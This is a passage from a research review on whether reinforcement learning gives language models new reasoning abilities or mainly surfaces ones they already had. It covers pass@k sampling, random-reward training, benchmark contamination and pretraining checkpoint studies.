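Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, published in September, ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They took 29 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, that the base model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest token and that the trained model got right. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model:

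| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems, so training had made it more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. But the problems were not close to the limit of its abilities. Each had qualified because of a single wrong answer, and the base model solved them on almost a quarter of its attempts. The sample is also small. If 10% of the problems that training fixes were beyond the base model's reach in 64 attempts, a sample of 29 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. A stronger test of search would start from problems that the base model had failed hundreds of times.

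### Scoring solutions under the base model

Evaluators can also calculate the probability the base model assigns to a correct solution, without waiting for the model to produce it. The raw probability is uninformative because any particular long text is improbable. For example, a 5,000-token answer with a perplexity of 1.4, which is quite ordinary for a model, has a probability of about 1 in $10^{730}$.

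The ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same solution is more useful. Suppose a trained model solves a problem half the time, and each of its correct solutions is 100,000 times less probable under the base model. The base model would produce one of these solutions about once in 200,000 attempts. It might also solve the problem in other ways, so this is a minimum success rate.

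Yue and colleagues scored trained models' answers under the base model, but only for two problems. Wu and colleagues scored solutions by other models instead. The perplexities of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on OlympiadBench were:

| Problems solved by | Under the base model | Under ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| ProRL only | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| Neither | 1.62 | 1.94 |

Before training, solutions to the problems ProRL gained were less probable than solutions to the problems it lost, but more probable than solutions to the problems neither model solved. This is consistent with training helping on borderline problems but not on those with even less probable solutions. The evidence is weak, since the first version of ProRL gained only three problems on this benchmark, and its solutions may differ from DeepSeek-R1's.

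### Changing the prompt

If a different prompt gives the base model the same gain as training, switching is the likely explanation. Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, which matched the results of training with the mode off, is one example. Du and colleagues tried adding worked examples to the prompt:

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base model, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
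| Trained model, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| Trained model, with examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

The examples produced nearly the whole gain on GSM8K and about a third of the gain on MATH-500. The MATH-500 result may underestimate what prompting can do, because the same examples lowered the trained model's score by 16 points and were probably a poor choice for these problems.

Removing part of the prompt can have a similar effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template, the standard markers around a user's message, sharply lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the template largely restored the accuracy it had without the template.

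### Changes inside the model

Du and colleagues also examined the model's internal activations to look for the source of the gain. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into features, many of which correspond to recognizable patterns in the text. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its checkpoints during GRPO, so that each feature had the same meaning throughout the run.

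Training mostly strengthened features for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting. It weakened features for the objects and units in the problems. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

The researchers then added the strengthened features to the untrained model's activations, a technique called steering:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Required format used |
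|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Trained model | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering the model reproduced the result of training without changing any weights. Most of the apparent gain came from putting answers where the checker could detect them.

Training for 2,000 additional steps had a larger effect, raising the share of problems answered correctly in any format from 30.0% for the base model to 40.8%. Du and colleagues call this a modest genuine gain in reasoning. If the test used 120 problems, as the confidence intervals in their other tests imply, the gain is 13 problems, and sampling noise could account for much of it. They measured the gain on single attempts, so it does not show whether coverage grew. The result does not conflict with the test on 29 problems, which used a different model.

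In another result, training apparently made a known computation last longer, which is closer to combination than to simple switching. Removing a small group of features associated with arithmetic lowered the trained model's GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%. Forcing the same features on in the base model raised its accuracy by only 6 points, while training raised it by about 34. The trained model kept these features active throughout an answer, but in the base model they faded.

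### Random rewards and other model families

Training a model with random rewards, without checking its answers, tests whether a gain depends on learning which answers are right. Because the rewards don't depend on the answers, the updates cancel out on average before clipping is applied. If accuracy still rises as much as it does with correct rewards, the model cannot have learned the solutions from the rewards. A smaller rise, or none, is harder to interpret, because a model may need correct feedback just to choose among methods it already knows.

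Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models improved considerably on standard benchmarks even when rewards were random, depended only on format or favoured wrong answers (as reported in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the experiment on MATH-500. Random rewards clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually made it worse.

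When a gain appears in one model family but not in another, the cause is probably something the first family learned before self-training. It could be a useful reasoning style or a memorized set of answers, and the comparison alone cannot show which.

### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if its problems were in a model's pretraining data. To detect this, researchers can give a model the first part of a problem and check whether it completes the wording and answers correctly. When Yan and colleagues ran such a test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B showed signs of memorization, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not.

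Yan and colleagues then tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B during training with incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, the correct answers became more probable while the text as a whole became less probable. For Llama, both became less probable. They interpret Qwen's result as the model learning to recall answers at the expense of its general command of language. They also raised or lowered Qwen's gains on contaminated benchmarks by changing the activity of certain neurons.

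Accuracy rose only slightly on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues used as an uncontaminated control. The same problems improved there whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so better formatting or an existing ability is a more likely cause than memorization. On the contaminated benchmarks, however, they treated every problem that changed from wrong to right as leaked, though some of those changes could also have had other causes.

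Contamination can inflate the gain on a single attempt, because training makes recall more reliable. It can also shrink the measurable gain in pass@k by raising the base model's score, since the base model may already produce a memorized answer in one of 256 attempts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that researchers have observed contamination in Qwen's mathematics models only on evaluation sets such as MATH-500. Memorization of the test problems cannot explain Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains on AIME 2025, because the model was released before the contest took place.

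### Gains from random rewards without leaked problems

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided contamination by generating new arithmetic problems. They trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which its developers had released from many points in its training. One checkpoint came from early in mid-training, a late stage that uses selected high-quality data. Its accuracy started at 13.5% and, with random rewards, rose by an average of 26.8 points across eight runs. Four of those runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

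The effect varied erratically across twelve mid-training checkpoints. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. But the gains cannot have come from leaked answers.

To find out what the model was responding to, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The gain points strongly to switching, since the training data contained nothing from which the model could learn arithmetic. However, 68.5% overstates the typical effect because it comes from the best run, and picking that run requires knowing the right answers.

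Mao and colleagues also trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on identical saved answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Because both trained on the same answers, answer quality cannot explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later checkpoint had abilities that its accuracy did not yet show. They measured only accuracy and leave the effect of random rewards on pass@k to future work.

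### Training from earlier pretraining checkpoints

Applying the same reinforcement learning to successive pretraining checkpoints shows how much a gain depends on earlier learning. With correct rewards, it raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on the arithmetic problems by 0.4 points when training started from the checkpoint at 34 billion pretraining tokens, and by 79.5 points when it started from the one at 3.9 trillion. Accuracy before the run predicted the result poorly. Two checkpoints that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

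In June 2026, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied the idea to coverage. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they tried several kinds of further training, using problems similar to GSM8K:

| Training from the checkpoint | Effect on pass@1 | Effect on pass@32 |
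|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning directly | Large gain | Large gain |
| Supervised fine-tuning on one written solution per problem | Gain | Large gain |
| Reinforcement learning after that fine-tuning | Further gain | Slight loss |

Direct reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. Bansal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model can solve, but that it merely sharpens existing abilities when fine-tuning has already shown the model solutions to the same problems.

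The contrast depends partly on the starting point. From 10 billion tokens onward, direct reinforcement learning and the two-stage route reached similar pass@32. The two-stage route therefore also widened coverage relative to the pretraining checkpoint, but the gain was attributed to the fine-tuning stage. A study that used the fine-tuned model as its base would report a loss in coverage for the same final model.

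The study does not show that the trained model found solutions beyond the checkpoint's practical reach, because it tested only up to 32 attempts. A model that solves every problem 2% of the time would have a pass@32 of 48%. With more attempts, the checkpoint might have overtaken the trained model. Diverse written solutions also improved coverage more than the model's own search did. Fine-tuning alone on about 23 solutions per problem beat direct reinforcement learning at both 8 and 32 attempts.

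Results were weaker on MATH, where direct reinforcement learning did worse than the two-stage route. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining narrowed the gap. A model with four times as many parameters started with higher accuracy but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints also failed, depending on the random seed, and the main results show the successful ones. In one failed run, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful run, but pass@32 on GSM8K fell.

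Both checkpoint studies indicate that the content of pretraining matters. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model had seen 34 billion tokens of mostly web text and gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning, while the much smaller model gained after 4 billion tokens with a large share of mathematics. The problems and training details differed, but the effect of the added mathematical text also suggests that reinforcement learning built on material from pretraining.

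### Which tests the four remedies have had

The table shows how each remedy does on each test. A dash means that none of the studies discussed above is known to have run that test on that remedy, though other studies may have.

| Test | Prolonged training | Entropy regularization | More weight on wrong answers | Hard problems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts by the base model | Up to 16,384 | Up to 256 | Up to 256 | Up to 256 |
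| Solutions scored under the base model | Solutions by other models | – | – | – |
| Different prompt or mode | Clearer format instructions | – | Thinking mode | – |
| Another model family | – | Gemma and Llama, without the base models' scores | Llama | – |
| Random rewards | – | – | – | – |
| Earlier pretraining checkpoints | – | – | – | – |

ProRL's lasting lead on the boxnet planning puzzles is the best candidate for a gain from combining skills or from search. Two tests that need little compute could help show whether the lead instead comes from easier access to pretrained knowledge. Researchers could measure how likely the base model is to produce ProRL's correct plans, and they could show the base model a few worked examples in the right format. Even if the results favored combination or search, the lead might reflect skills that came from the base model's teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

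For training on wrong answers, the Qwen3-4B result favours switching as the explanation, while the Llama results showed no gain in coverage to explain. A useful control would be to penalize randomly chosen answers. If that preserved coverage equally well, the benefit would come from keeping outputs varied rather than from penalizing wrong answers specifically.

Most evidence on entropy regularization and hard problems comes from pass@k comparisons with limited numbers of attempts, which cannot separate the three explanations. Bansal and colleagues used standard GRPO and did not study variants that preserve entropy or aim to raise pass@k, so it is unknown whether such variants would change their results at early checkpoints.

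### What solutions to open problems show

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model cannot have memorized the solution or copied it from a teacher. This rules out contamination, the simplest form of switching. It also shows that a heavily trained model can do more than repeat known solutions, which benchmarks with published answers cannot establish.

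But a proof can be new to mathematicians and still be within the base model's reach. Suppose the final model finds such a proof in one attempt out of 100. If the model from before reinforcement learning would find it once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning cut the number of attempts needed by a factor of ten. If the earlier model would need a billion attempts, reinforcement learning made the proof reachable in practice. We couldn't tell these cases apart by looking at the proof alone.

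To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to run the model from each stage of training on the same problem, with the same tools, token limits and number of attempts. They would also have to check complete proofs, because a model can guess that a conjecture is false without being able to prove it. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published such a comparison. Without one, researchers cannot tell from the disproof whether pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or extensive search at inference time made the solution reachable.
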